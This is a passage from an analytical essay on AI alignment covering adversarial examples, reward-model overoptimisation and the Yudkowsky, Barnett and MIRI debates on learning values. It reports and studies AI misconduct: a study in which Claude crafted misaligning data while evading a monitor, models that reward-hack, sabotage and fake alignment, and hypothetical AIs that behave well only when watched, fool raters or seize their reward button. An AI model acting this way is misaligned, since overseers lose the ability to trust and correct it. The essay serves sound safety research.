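Yudkowsky worried that examples contain too little of what people mean, and some of the 2026 results suggest that they can also contain things nobody intended. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied three unwanted traits in Google's Gemini: negative emotion, confusion about the date, and blackmail in a contrived scenario. Developers often fine-tune a model on responses written by another model, called the teacher. The natural way to remove a trait is to delete the responses that display it, but this worked surprisingly badly.

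Engels and Nanda traced the date confusion and the blackmail largely to the teacher. For some small sets of prompts, replacing the teacher's responses with another model's removed the trait, but deleting the prompts did not. The remaining responses may still have carried the trait, and the replacements may have counteracted it. The researchers still don't know which features of the data are responsible.

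People can exploit this. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked Claude to produce examples that would misalign a small research model without alerting a monitor like the ones Anthropic uses to screen data. Claude could practise against the monitor, and with enough tries it succeeded, mainly by placing the bad behaviour inside stories and role-play. The researchers also cite earlier work in which individually innocuous biographical facts produced broad misalignment.

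This further supports Legg's view that models pick up subtle human patterns from very little data. It is less encouraging for Hibbard's plan, which relied on people to correct the machine's classifications, because people can approve every example in a dataset without knowing what a model will learn from the whole set.

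## Adversarial examples and the search for the highest-scoring case

Image classifiers showed, long before language models did, that a network can learn more from its examples than people see in them. In 2014 Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that they could make a network mislabel a photograph it had labelled correctly by altering the image too slightly for anyone to notice. Such a picture is an adversarial example, an input designed to make a trained model misclassify it.

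Networks with excellent test scores make errors of this kind on inputs very close to ones they classify correctly, so their boundaries can't match the human ones. How much this supports Yudkowsky's argument depends on why the errors exist and whether they resemble the mistake he had in mind.

### How small changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that the boundaries were too simple, whereas researchers had first suspected that they were very irregular. Their account starts from a linear classifier, which multiplies the brightness of each pixel by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Someone who knows the weights can brighten every pixel with a positive weight and darken every pixel with a negative one, each by a small amount ε. If there are n pixels and the average size of a weight is m, the score rises by ε × m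 × n. The total rise therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though each pixel changes only slightly.

Suppose a smile classifier takes grey images 256 pixels on a side, with brightness running from 0 to 1 in 255 steps. Each pixel has a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, and a score above zero means "smile". A photograph of a frown scores −2. Moving each of the 65,536 pixels one step in whichever direction raises the score adds 1/255 × 0.01 × 65,536, or about 2.57, so the frown now scores 0.57 and counts as a smile. If the steps went up or down at random, their effects would mostly cancel out, typically shifting the score by only about 0.01. A test on ordinary or slightly noisy photographs would therefore almost never reveal the problem.

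Designers keep real networks fairly close to linear because that makes them easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues calculated whether making each pixel lighter or darker would increase a network's error, then shifted every pixel that way by the same amount. On handwritten digits, they used a shift of a quarter of the range from black to white, which leaves the digits readable. One network misclassified 89.4 per cent of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent in its wrong answers. A combination of twelve networks trained with different random seeds still misclassified 91.1 per cent when the changes targeted all twelve.

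The linear account is incomplete, however. It assumes that a picture and its altered copy lie in the same region, where the network behaves linearly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that they lie in different regions, and that the network is less linear in the adversarial direction than in a random one. The account explains how small changes can have a large effect, but not why training gives networks the weights it does.

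### Features that people cannot see

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that the tiny changes often add real evidence for the wrong class. They call a feature useful if it tends to go with the correct label, and robust if it still does after the most damaging small change possible. A dog's ears are useful and robust. A faint texture might also go with "dog" across thousands of photographs, but a small change could remove or reverse it. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it does not favor the ears over the texture.

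They tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They might take a picture of a dog, alter it slightly so that a standard network called it a cat, and relabel it "cat". They did this to the whole training set, so the pictures looked mislabelled to a person. Then they trained new networks on these pictures alone and tested them on normal photographs with normal labels. They repeated the experiment on a reduced version of ImageNet.

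| Training pictures | Accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 pictures | Accuracy on normal reduced-ImageNet pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Normal pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Each altered towards a randomly chosen class, and relabelled | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Each altered towards a class fixed by its original class, and relabelled | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would get about 10 per cent on CIFAR-10. The last row is the most striking because the visible features in that training set were misleading. If every dog in the training set is labelled "cat", a learner that relies on ears and tails will call normal dogs cats and get them all wrong. The network got 43.7 per cent right, so it must have relied on something people can't see.

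Unlike "grue", these hidden features help to classify unlabelled photographs. Independently trained networks also tend to learn similar features, which would explain why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another. This counts against the hope that useful concepts will turn out to be human concepts, because the networks learned similar regularities in the world and still drew a boundary that people reject.

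People and networks classify an altered image of a dog differently because they are sensitive to different details, not because they have different values. A person who hated dogs would still classify the image as other people do. Adversarial examples are therefore good evidence for Yudkowsky's claim that a learner's bias may not match ours, but they don't support the further claim that the mismatch comes from values the learner doesn't share.

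Hidden features don't account for every adversarial example, as Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged. Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that don't transfer to other networks and can't be used to train a new network to classify normal pictures. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in one particular set of weights. A developer might catch a bug by comparing several networks, but the comparison won't reveal a hidden feature that they all use.

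Errors can also remain when the right boundary is simple. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* (Zack Davis, 2024) describes an experiment in which Justin Gilmer and colleagues trained a network to tell points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a surrounding sphere of radius 1.3, in a high-dimensional space. After a million examples, the network made no mistakes on 10 million test points. Yet its boundary was wrong in most dimensions, so it had to misclassify some points on the spheres. A person who thought to measure the distance from the centre would have found the rule after a few examples.

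### Changes that sway people

Adversarial images can affect human vision too. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) reports a study in which people looked at adversarial images and guessed which label a computer had given each one. They did well above chance on most of the images. This is weak evidence about what people see, though, because the subjects were trying to predict a machine's answer and chose from a list of labels.

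A later experiment by Guy Gaziv, Michael Lee and James DiCarlo, which Davis also describes, measured people's judgements. The researchers trained classifiers to resist small changes, then searched for somewhat larger changes that would still fool the classifiers. When people saw the results for up to 0.8 seconds, their judgements changed too. Random changes of the same size had no effect.

The changes were modest but well above the minimum that fools an ordinary network. Gaziv and colleagues allowed changes of up to 30, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared differences between two pictures' values. On this scale, two ImageNet pictures are typically about 130 apart, and changing every value in one of them by one brightness step moves it only about 1.5.

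So people make some errors of the same general kind, though networks make far more of them, and on pictures much closer to normal ones. A glance of under a second is also a poor test of considered judgement, and someone who studied the same picture might correct the mistake. The finding is still a problem for Hibbard's revised design, because a machine that searches for whatever people will accept may find cases that fool them too.

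### Whether training can remove the errors

The standard defence, adversarial training, has a network practise on the worst changes its trainers can find. Aleksander Madry and colleagues expressed the goal as choosing the network's adjustable numbers, θ, to minimise the average of

max L(θ, x + δ, y), taken over all changes δ no larger than ε,

where x is a picture, y is its label, and L is large when the network gets the label wrong. An early version by Goodfellow and colleagues cut one network's error rate on altered digits from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent, although its remaining mistakes were still very confident. Madry's digit classifier held up until the changes became large enough to mean something to a person, such as deleting part of the loop of a 9 so that it resembled a 4 or a 7.

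In 2018, Yudkowsky and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano disagreed about how far this could go. Yudkowsky expected any network trained in the usual way to keep "weird squiggles" in what it had learned, which a powerful intelligence could find, and he did not think more computing power would remove them. Christiano guessed that getting every slightly altered picture right just takes a larger network and more data than getting most pictures right. He thought adversarial training would probably work with enough of both. Davis leaned towards Christiano in 2024, mainly because of Gaziv's results. If the changes that fool a classifier also fool people, the classifier must have learned much the same animal categories that people use.

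Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) report in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that networks are still nowhere near as robust as human vision. The usual test on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of things such as cats and lorries, lets an attacker change each colour value in a picture by up to 8 steps out of 255. Under attack, a standard network that gets 94.78 per cent of normal pictures right gets none right, and one of the best of the 18 networks in the study gets 71 per cent. These results don't refute Christiano's guess, which was about what would happen with enough capacity and data, but Yudkowsky's prediction has held up well after more than a decade of work on such small pictures.

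Salvatore and colleagues also offer a new explanation of adversarial examples, based on the set of all images that a network assigns to a class with more than 90 per cent confidence. They sampled this set by starting from random noise and adjusting it until the network was confident, then estimated the set's dimension, which is roughly the number of independent ways its members can vary. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers. A standard network's "cat" images varied in about 3,060 dimensions, while natural photographs of any one class varied in about 10 or 20, depending on the measure. A set that varies in nearly every direction passes close to almost any picture, so a photograph of a dog is almost always close to an image the network classifies as a cat.

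Across the 18 networks, the more robust ones had lower-dimensional sets, as this explanation predicts, but even the best had a dimension of about 250. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the networks, because people would also recognise cartoon cats and cats in very grainy photographs, which the natural pictures don't include. Starting from noise also builds a lot of variation into the samples. Even so, remarkably little adjustment turns noise into an image that a network confidently classifies as a cat.

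A commenter on Davis's essay raised a more basic problem with adversarial training as a model for aligning powerful AI. Adversarial training assumes that any picture within a small distance of a labelled one should have the same label. That assumption gives the right label for the altered dog, but no labelled case is close to a galaxy full of molecular smileys.

### The nearest error and the highest score

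An adversarial example is an error that its designer deliberately keeps close to a familiar case. Yudkowsky's machine instead searches everything it could make for whatever scores highest, however unfamiliar the result.

The imaginary smile classifier shows how different the two searches are. Suppose a uniformly grey image scores zero and a clear photograph of a smile scores 2. The highest-scoring image is white where the weight is positive and black where it is negative, and it scores about 328. It contains no face unless the weights happen to form one. Goodfellow and colleagues examined the corresponding pattern for a real linear classifier trained on handwritten 3s and 7s and found that a person couldn't readily connect it with either digit.

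They also fed networks pure random noise. A standard digit classifier assigned 98 per cent of the noise images to some digit with more than 50 per cent confidence. They think this happens because linear models give more extreme answers the further an input is from the training examples. Another design, the RBF network, is confident only about inputs close to its training examples, and it made no such mistakes. But it was also poor at recognising digits that looked different from those examples, much as a conservative concept rejects harmless new cases along with dangerous ones.

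Salvatore and colleagues ran a closer test on CLIP, a model trained on a large collection of pictures with text. CLIP scores how well a picture matches a description. An ordinary photograph typically scores about 0.3 against a simple description of its contents, and random noise scores about 0.25. The researchers searched for images that scored at least 0.6 against descriptions such as "a photo of a bedroom". They found many, and all the samples they show look like noise. The search worked just as well when they replaced the description with a string of meaningless letters.

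An image can score twice as high as a real photograph and contain nothing a person would recognise. This is worse than the molecular smiley, which at least has the shape of a smile. It is also a difficulty for Legg's view that learning from a vast range of sources produces reliable abstractions, since CLIP learned from a far wider range than a classifier trained on ten kinds of small picture. Legg could answer that CLIP is weak by the standards he had in mind, or point to the most robust CIFAR-10 networks, where the same kind of search produced a recognisable horse, dog and deer. But those classes had unusually low dimension, and in nearly all other cases the images still looked like noise.

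### The dispute about faces

A similar disagreement arose in 2022 over whether networks that generate pictures should make people more optimistic. Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) responded to Yudkowsky's argument that human value is fragile. In his example, an AI with every human value except boredom might fill the future with endless repetitions of one ideal moment. Grace replied that faces are fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose doesn't look normal, but networks that learn from photographs of faces don't leave out the nose. A child drawing from memory might leave it out, just as a person writing down human values from memory might leave out boredom.

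Grace illustrated this with eight generated faces that she had not hand-picked. All of them looked like ordinary people, though she acknowledged that she had once seen a generated face made of neon green goo. She thought an AI that learned her values as well as networks learn faces might carry them out better than she does.

Nate Soares of MIRI wrote "wake me when the allegedly maximally-facelike image looks human". He accepted that AIs can work out what a face is, but argued that if you ask one for the most face-like thing possible, you get something that doesn't look much like a human face.

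Critics replied that nobody uses these systems that way. A generator samples from the range of faces it has learned and does not search for the most extreme one. One critic suggested that the nearest sensible equivalent of Soares's request was the most typical face the generator can make, and that this face looks perfectly normal.

Soares's defenders thought this missed the purpose of the comparison. They argued that someone who wants an excellent essay wants the one that scores highest for quality, not the most probable one, which for a language model may be a single word. The measure of quality therefore has to be accurate even for the essay that the search finds. The defenders also pointed out that the website Grace used had trained its generator against a second network, which judges whether a picture is a real photograph. They expected that a search for the picture this second network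 scored highest would produce something horrible, but nobody in the discussion tried it.

The critics also answered the essay example, saying that a system can combine a measure of quality with a model of what real essays are like, and look for good essays among the realistic ones. Modern image generators work much like this when they follow a written description. A defender objected that this trades quality for typicality, which matters little for faces but a great deal if the best plans or futures are unlike anything in the training data. One of the critics said that planning systems of this type do produce higher-scoring but less realistic plans when users give the score more weight.

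Grace was comparing how people write values down with how networks learn them, and the generated faces support her on that. They don't show that a network's score for "face" or "good" is safe to maximise, and the CLIP images are strong evidence that it isn't. Soares's objection applies to Hibbard's 2001 design, which maximises such a score. It applies much less to an AI that imitated the conduct of good people, which would be more like a face generator. Davis reached a similar view in 2024. He agreed that networks have made people less likely to accidentally omit one component of human value, but warned that a judge of good actions that is nearly always right on natural cases isn't safe to use for "an enormous search for unnatural (highly optimized) inputs".

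### Optimising a learned reward

Developers of language models run smaller searches of this kind. They show people pairs of answers, train a network called a reward model to predict which answer people will prefer, and train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model plays the role of Hibbard's recogniser.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as the search for high-scoring answers intensifies. Having people judge the answers at every stage would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model instead. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers, set aside a tenth for testing, and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on the rest. They then optimised a language model's answers for a proxy's score and tracked the gold score.

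The simplest method is to generate n answers and keep the one the proxy likes best. The other is reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself. In both cases, Gao and colleagues measured how far the answers had moved from the original model's by d, the square root of a standard statistical measure of the difference between two distributions. For the best of n answers, d² = log n − (n − 1)/n. The gold score R, counted from zero at the start, closely followed these formulas:

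Best of n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. Under both formulas, the gold score rises at first and then falls, while the proxy's score keeps rising. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, for example, choosing the best of about 150 answers would give the highest gold score. Choosing the best of 24 million would be no better than taking the first answer, and choosing from more would be worse. Gao and colleagues worked out the best-of-n formula from searches of up to 1,000 answers, then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

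Random error in the proxy can't easily explain the fall. Suppose the proxy's score were the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise both followed bell curves of the same width. The gold score would then rise, on average, by half as much as the proxy's score, but it would never fall. So either the noise has a different shape, or the proxy's errors are systematically different among the answers it scores highest. We would expect the second from Yudkowsky's argument.

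Larger proxies and more data both improved the results, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons a proxy did hardly better than chance. The researchers also compared language models of two sizes. Both reached their best gold score at almost the same distance, although the researchers had expected the larger one to exploit the proxy's mistakes faster. This is mildly reassuring about capability, but it is only one comparison between models that are tiny by current standards.

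The gold model had the same general design as the proxies, so they may have shared errors that people would not make, and the real gap between a reward model and human judgement could be larger. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied newer methods that train the language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's judgements in place of human ones and found the same rise and fall, which the formula for reinforcement learning also fitted well. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as the length of an answer. Correcting for length did not stop the decline and may have made it worse.

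The learned score is a good guide until the quality of the answers peaks, and developers who check the answers independently can stop the search there. Hibbard's defenders would want people to use a recogniser this way, but it requires a judge who can still tell good answers from bad ones when the search has gone further than usual. People could also label the bad answers that the search turns up and retrain the reward model on them, as Hibbard's 2004 design would have done. It is hard to calculate how much this would help. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but found no explicit law for its effect, and it still describes accurate laws of this kind as an eventual goal.

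## Whether knowing the boundary changes what an AI pursues

The reward models Gao and colleagues studied failed because they misjudged answers found by a long search. Hibbard and Legg could hope that a much better learner would draw every boundary where people do. Yudkowsky and his colleagues at MIRI have replied that such an AI could know exactly what people value and still pursue something else.

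The disagreement is hard to follow because people use "understanding human values" to mean several different things. An AI that can predict what people would say about any outcome has the knowledge, but it may lie about it or withhold it. Value identification goes further and gives people a function that distinguishes valuable outcomes from others, so they can ask about an outcome and rely on the answer. Even an AI that gives good answers may not act on them, just as a burglar may know what a householder would object to, and describe it honestly to the police, without giving up burglary.

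### An exact concept of a smile

Near the end of *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky supposes that Hibbard's machine understands smiles perfectly, having argued earlier that it would misunderstand them. Its concept covers exactly the human facial expressions that Hibbard would call smiles. As in the original scenario, it pleases its programmers while it is weak. Once it is superintelligent and has its own nanotechnology, it tears off people's faces, wires them into permanent smiles and makes endless copies of them.

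The machine has made no classification errors. Hibbard wanted people to be happy, and smiles are a sign of happiness only as long as people produce them in the usual way. One could object that the machine's concept was never exact, because Hibbard wouldn't call a wired face a smile if he knew about the wires. But to exclude wired faces, the concept would have to include what caused the expression and how the person feels, which would make "smile" another word for happiness.

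The scenario also answers part of Legg's objection. Legg had said that a superintelligence would not confuse smiling faces with happy people. Yudkowsky replied in the comments that this makes Hibbard's plan worse, because a machine reinforced for smiles that can tell them from happiness will keep pursuing smiles.

A commenter on the post noticed that such a machine would have little interest in the programmers' own smiles. Suppose that pleasing them yields 100 smiles a day for ten years, or 365,000, while copying faces would yield a million a second, or 86.4 billion a day. If the machine only wants as many smiles as possible, even a 1 in 100,000 chance of one day of copying is worth more to it than the ten years of pleasing the programmers. Its main reason to behave well early on would be to avoid alarming anyone. It might avoid producing smiles in disturbing ways, and tell the programmers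 that it had grasped the morality behind their training. An accurate model of human judgement would help it do this convincingly.

The machine with the wires does what it was built to do. The scenario therefore shows that an exact boundary for the wrong concept can be disastrous, but not that an AI would ignore the right concept if its makers had managed to make that its goal.

### The genie that knows what you meant

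Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, made the argument more general in a 2013 essay called *The genie knows, but doesn't care*. Someone asks a superintelligence to fulfil their values and gets a heap of ashes. The wisher reasons that this can't have happened, because a superintelligence can't have been too stupid to understand the wish or too weak to grant it, and nobody built it to be cruel. This overlooks the possibility that it understood the wish but didn't care what the wisher meant.

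Richard Loosemore and others had argued that an AI would have to be very confused to think that "maximise human pleasure" meant putting everyone on a dopamine drip. They thought an AI that confused would be confused about everything else too, and so would never become powerful. In reply, Bensinger agreed that a superintelligence would know what people meant. But he thought this knowledge would be part of its beliefs about the world, and that nothing forces an AI's goal to match everything it knows.

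Bensinger's main objection to telling an AI to do what we mean is that the AI needs a goal before it can understand that instruction. He imagined programmers writing a simple "seed" AI that improves itself until it is superintelligent. The seed is too simple to understand an instruction like "become friendly once you know what that means", so the programmers have to spell out in code what counts as friendly, and the superintelligence inherits their mistakes. It will eventually understand that they regret those mistakes, but it will have no reason to correct them. The programmers can't ask the superintelligence for help in writing the seed, because the superintelligence doesn't exist yet.

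MIRI's technical agenda used evolution to make a similar point. Sex evolved because it led to reproduction, but people who learn this do not start to find contraception abhorrent. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because our ancestors had no concept of reproductive fitness while selection was shaping their desires, so they could hardly have come to want it. A language model already has the concepts of good and bad conduct when its developers begin to train its behaviour.

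Bensinger's assumption about timing has held up poorly. By 2023, some AI systems understood ordinary English instructions but were far too weak to resist correction. Bensinger has acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky did not expect AI to handle language so well so early.

### Barnett's argument from GPT-4

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) argued that MIRI should think alignment easier than it had before. He acknowledged that MIRI had never expected a superintelligence to misunderstand people. But he claimed that MIRI had expected difficulty both in writing down a function that captures what people value and, separately, in getting an AI to care about it. He argued that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, had made the first task much easier.

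He had good evidence that MIRI once took the first difficulty seriously. In a 2017 talk, Soares described the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse tells a magic broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares called this a fairly realistic picture of AI, and his first explanation for the flood was that Mickey's goal left out other things Mickey cared about. He also said that the critical work was both in learning the right objective and in connecting the AI's search for good actions to that objective. In a 2016 paper, he had written that it would be difficult to safely extract people's preferences from a model of a human.

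Barnett also cited *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, an essay by Yudkowsky about someone who wants to rescue their mother from a burning building. They wish for her to be farther from its centre, but don't specify that she should arrive alive and unhurt. Yudkowsky concluded that a full description of the judgements a person would make about such outcomes must be finite but very long. Barnett took this to mean that a function would be good enough if it reproduced an ordinary person's judgements, and he thought GPT-4 was close. People could describe an outcome to it, ask whether the outcome was good and usually get a sensible answer. He expected later models to do this about as reliably as people, and offered to bet on it.

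Barnett did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values. A year later he wrote that many readers had misunderstood him, partly because his wording had been careless, and he restated his point in terms of behaviour. Around 2015, people worried that an AI would follow a slightly faulty goal to its literal extreme, but language models usually do what the user meant.

But Barnett treats two standards as the same. He describes value identification as finding a function that an AI could safely optimise, and he also calls a function adequate if it is about as good as human judgement. People judge ordinary outcomes well enough, but nobody knows whether their judgement would remain reliable in a search through every possible outcome for the one they would rate highest. CLIP also scores ordinary photographs sensibly, but the search for its highest scores produced noise.

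### The replies from MIRI

Yudkowsky wrote in the comments on *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that at no point since 1996 had he thought a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what people would approve of. He distinguished getting something into an AI's predictions from getting it into its preferences, and said MIRI had always been talking about preferences. He thought better predictions would help only in the way that low-friction ball bearings would help someone trying to build a perpetual motion machine.

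Yudkowsky also said that nobody has a reliable way to give an AI any particular preference. People might still manage it if the preference were very simple, but human values are complex, so far more has to go right. Barnett replied, correctly, that he had never made the claim Yudkowsky rebutted. But Yudkowsky had also given a reason why Barnett's actual claim might matter less than it seemed to.

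One participant suggested a way to reconcile the two positions. In this summary, Yudkowsky thinks complicated values are hard to put into an AI, while Barnett thinks a very short instruction, to ask GPT what is good, now refers to those values. Barnett called the summary reasonably accurate. If his view is right, an AI needs to care only about what a particular function returns, and the complexity stays inside the function.

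A defender of MIRI replied that "phone a random person and ask what's good" is an equally short instruction, and nobody thinks it solves the problem. Critics thought this comparison unfair because the person would be slower and less intelligent than the AI and would know little about the decision, whereas a language model built into the system could follow all the AI's reasoning. Their answer is reasonable about speed and context, but it doesn't explain why the AI would want the model's honest verdict rather than a favourable one.

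Yudkowsky raised the same difficulty in a 2024 exchange with Barnett. The function that produces a score has to exist physically, perhaps as a person pressing a button or a program running on a computer, so an AI that pursues a high score can try to control the button or the computer. Barnett replied that he was more optimistic about keeping supervisors in control, because evaluating an answer tends to be easier than producing one and people can use other AI tools to help. Their disagreement was now about supervision, so GPT-4's skill at answering moral questions could not settle it.

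Soares gave the most useful reply, because he identified what Barnett's evidence left out. He had no doubt that a model could work out what to do if Alice is in labour and the car has a flat tyre. The hard part, he wrote, was "singling out concepts that are robustly worth optimizing for", and he didn't think ordinary people could do this directly either. They might do it indirectly, by having an AI pursue whatever careful people would conclude was worth pursuing. He guessed that an indirect approach like this was right, and estimated that choosing a goal was less than a fifth of the whole problem. He thought most of the rest was getting an AI to pursue any chosen goal at all.

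Barnett's argument therefore shows less than he wanted, but he is still partly right. Before language models, nobody could describe an arbitrary outcome to a machine in English and get a sensible moral judgement. A reviewer of his post wrote that many people, not only those at MIRI, had changed their minds about this between about 2007 and 2023, and that some were reluctant to say so.

### "One of communication"

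The historical dispute is partly about a sentence in *Magical Categories*. Yudkowsky wrote that novices think the problem is how to coerce an AI into doing what people want, but that "the real problem of Friendly AI is one of communication". He meant conveying the boundaries of categories like "good", which no training data available during the AI's "childhood" can fully mark out. Fifteen years later he said the problem had always been about preferences.

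Critics read the 2008 sentence as saying that the AI won't care about goodness because it won't know what goodness is. On this reading, if programmers can't teach the AI the boundary, it will search for something other than goodness and find that instead. A language model that has learned the boundary from data would then remove what Yudkowsky had called the real problem, and the later emphasis on caring would be a change of position.

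His defenders say that he meant communication with the part of the AI that sets its goals. In Hibbard's design, the recogniser became the machine's values, so teaching it a boundary also gave the machine a goal. The word "childhood" matters too, because people have to convey the boundary while they can still shape the AI, and what a superintelligence later works out for itself comes too late.

The defenders are right about what Yudkowsky expected a superintelligence to know, since he told Hibbard in 2006 that it could certainly distinguish a smiley face from a human one. But even on their reading, the sentence is a prediction that people will struggle to convey the boundary early in the AI's development, and the critics have a point about that prediction. A 2010 exchange suggests why he expected this difficulty. When someone remarked that controlling the Earth's destiny was only modestly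 harder than understanding a sentence in English, Yudkowsky replied "Well said". If that were true, an AI that understood English would already be almost too powerful to correct, and people would have hardly any time to use its understanding.

In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* saying that some people were misrepresenting it. He wrote that the story was about how complicated human values are, not about what an AI would fail to understand. The note is consistent with his emails to Hibbard, but it doesn't address Barnett's earlier criticism of the use of that complexity in a larger argument about why aligning AI is hard.

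### Asking a model about molecular smileys

In the comment where he called Yudkowsky's counting arguments irrelevant, Turner bet that a language model would get the original example, the molecular smiley, right. He then asked one and reported that it did.

Paul Crowley objected that Yudkowsky would have predicted the same answer. Training had rewarded the model for answers that people rate highly, so it was not trying to maximise smiley faces. People would rate an answer in favour of molecular smileys poorly, and the model was not powerful enough to get high ratings except by giving answers people liked. On this view, the question tests the model's ability and gives no evidence about what the model would do with more power.

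Another commenter thought this was too lenient on the essay, because "answers that people rate highly" is itself a complicated category that depends on human values. If training examples convey such categories badly, a model trained on ratings should say bizarre things when asked an unfamiliar question, as Microsoft's early Bing chatbot sometimes did. A model that answers such questions well has learned a boundary that the essay said would be hard to learn. A third commenter objected that Crowley assumed language models try to maximise their reward, a claim Turner has long disputed.

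Turner's test is good evidence of value identification in one case, but that case is now very easy. Yudkowsky's smiley example has been on the web since 2006, along with many discussions of why the smileys would be bad, so the answer was probably in the training data of any model trained on web text. A fairer test would use a case that nobody had written about but on which people agree, since without agreement there would be no right answer to compare with the model's.

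Armstrong's disguised plucked chicken comes closer to this, though only as an anecdote about one prompt. Claude Fable 5 mistook the chicken for a human, but it reasoned well about the description in the prompt. It argued that any definition of "human" that excluded small, pale or slow people would be a bad one, and it advised the objector to find a plucked bird instead of grabbing a neighbour by the neck.

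A commenter on Armstrong's post pointed out that an onlooker would have seen a chicken immediately, whereas the model had only a few words to judge from. Barnett's function has the same practical limit, because it judges an outcome from someone's description of it. If the description comes from an AI that is pursuing a favourable judgement, the function could approve a terrible outcome even if it judges descriptions perfectly.

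### How understanding becomes a motive

People who think it is harder to make an AI care about human values than to make it understand them need to explain why training would succeed at teaching facts but fail at teaching goals. In the comments on Barnett's post, Bensinger argued that reality "bites back" against false beliefs. Faulty reasoning that makes an AI worse at psychology will probably make it worse at biochemistry and economics too, so pressure to do well in any of these fields tends to improve its performance in all of them. But an AI can care less about human welfare without being any worse at predicting the movements of the planets.

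A critic replied that developers can penalize bad preferences too. If half of a model's training examples reward it for acting well, training corrects bad conduct just as it corrects false beliefs, and the corrections become subtler as the mistakes do. For example, a model that learned never to lie would be corrected if it told the truth to Nazis looking for someone in hiding.

Bensinger answered this with the example of an AI that is trained to make as much diamond as possible but comes to want to calculate digits of pi. If it also believes that making diamond is the best way to get what it wants, perhaps because its programmers are watching, it will make just as much diamond as an AI that wants diamond for its own sake, so training would not favour one over the other.

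The two AIs behave identically on every training example and differently once the programmers stop watching. The examples therefore underdetermine an AI's goals, just as they underdetermine its concepts, and in both cases this shows only that training may go wrong. Critics of counting arguments can fairly ask why training would produce a roundabout motive when a direct one fits the examples just as well.

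Another participant in the discussion suggested that the answer depends on how complicated a goal is for an AI that already has a good model of the world. As an invented example, suppose that describing human values from scratch takes a million bits, but an AI that already has the concept can refer to it in 20. The complexity of human values then hardly counts against them as a goal. But if the AI can refer to "whatever my raters approve of" in 18 bits, a learner that halves a goal's weight for each extra bit would favour the raters' approval by four to one. A rich model of people therefore makes both the intended goal and its closest rivals far easier to learn.

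Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar argument in *If AIs are trained on human data, doesn't that make them likelier to care about human concepts?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They allow that human concepts might get mixed into an AI's drives, and that some of those drives might survive in a superintelligence. They still expect most versions of caring to end badly, because few of them are exactly right. This is plausible for an AI that will remake the world to suit its goal, but less clear for one that does limited jobs and accepts correction, since people can tolerate colleagues whose values are only roughly right.

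The experiments so far suggest that an AI can know the boundary without acting on it, but that the gap between knowing and acting can be small. In 2022 OpenAI trained InstructGPT to follow instructions, using examples written by people and people's ratings of its answers. Evaluators preferred its answers to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger but lacked that training. GPT-3 presumably knew more about what people want, but it had learned to continue text rather than to help. Kutasov and colleagues' work suggests the same, since Claude Sonnet 4 wrote much of the advice that stopped most of its own misbehaviour.

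A model's understanding sometimes changes how training affects its motives. MacDiarmid and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks went on to sabotage work and fake agreement with its developers' aims. When the researchers told the model during training that this kind of cheating was acceptable, the wider misbehaviour did not follow. The cheating was the same in both cases, so the difference must have come from how the model interpreted it. This result doesn't fit well with the view that an AI's knowledge of human norms is separate from its goals.

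Some commenters on Barnett's post doubted that the distinction applies to a system like GPT-4, which helps its users by predicting what a helpful answer would be. One asked how anybody could know that such a model only predicts human preferences and doesn't share them. Vojta Kovarik, who broadly supports MIRI's position, granted that current models do care about people's preferences. He thought the real question was whether a powerful AI would care robustly, which would require it to have no conflicting concerns, extend its care correctly to new situations, and keep doing so under much heavier optimisation. He said he would become more optimistic if developers could, without adding filters, build models that users couldn't trick into misbehaving.

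### Approval now and approval on reflection

Human approval may be the closest alternative to human values as a goal for an AI. Yudkowsky told Legg in 2008 that an AI would need to know what people can be persuaded to approve, including by appeals to religion or nationalism. He thought the AI would have no more reason to work out what people would approve on reflection than a person has to add up the computer codes for the letters in a sentence.

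Training on ratings can't easily separate what people value from what they rate highly, because the raters might be fooled. Soares recalled an old example of Yudkowsky's in which an AI is unsure whether its goal is what people value or whatever they give a thumbs-up. It could find out by constructing something that looks good to people but isn't, and seeing how they rate it. If they give it a thumbs-up, the AI would conclude that its goal is whatever gets a thumbs-up, which is the wrong goal. An AI that understands people better will be better at constructing such an example.

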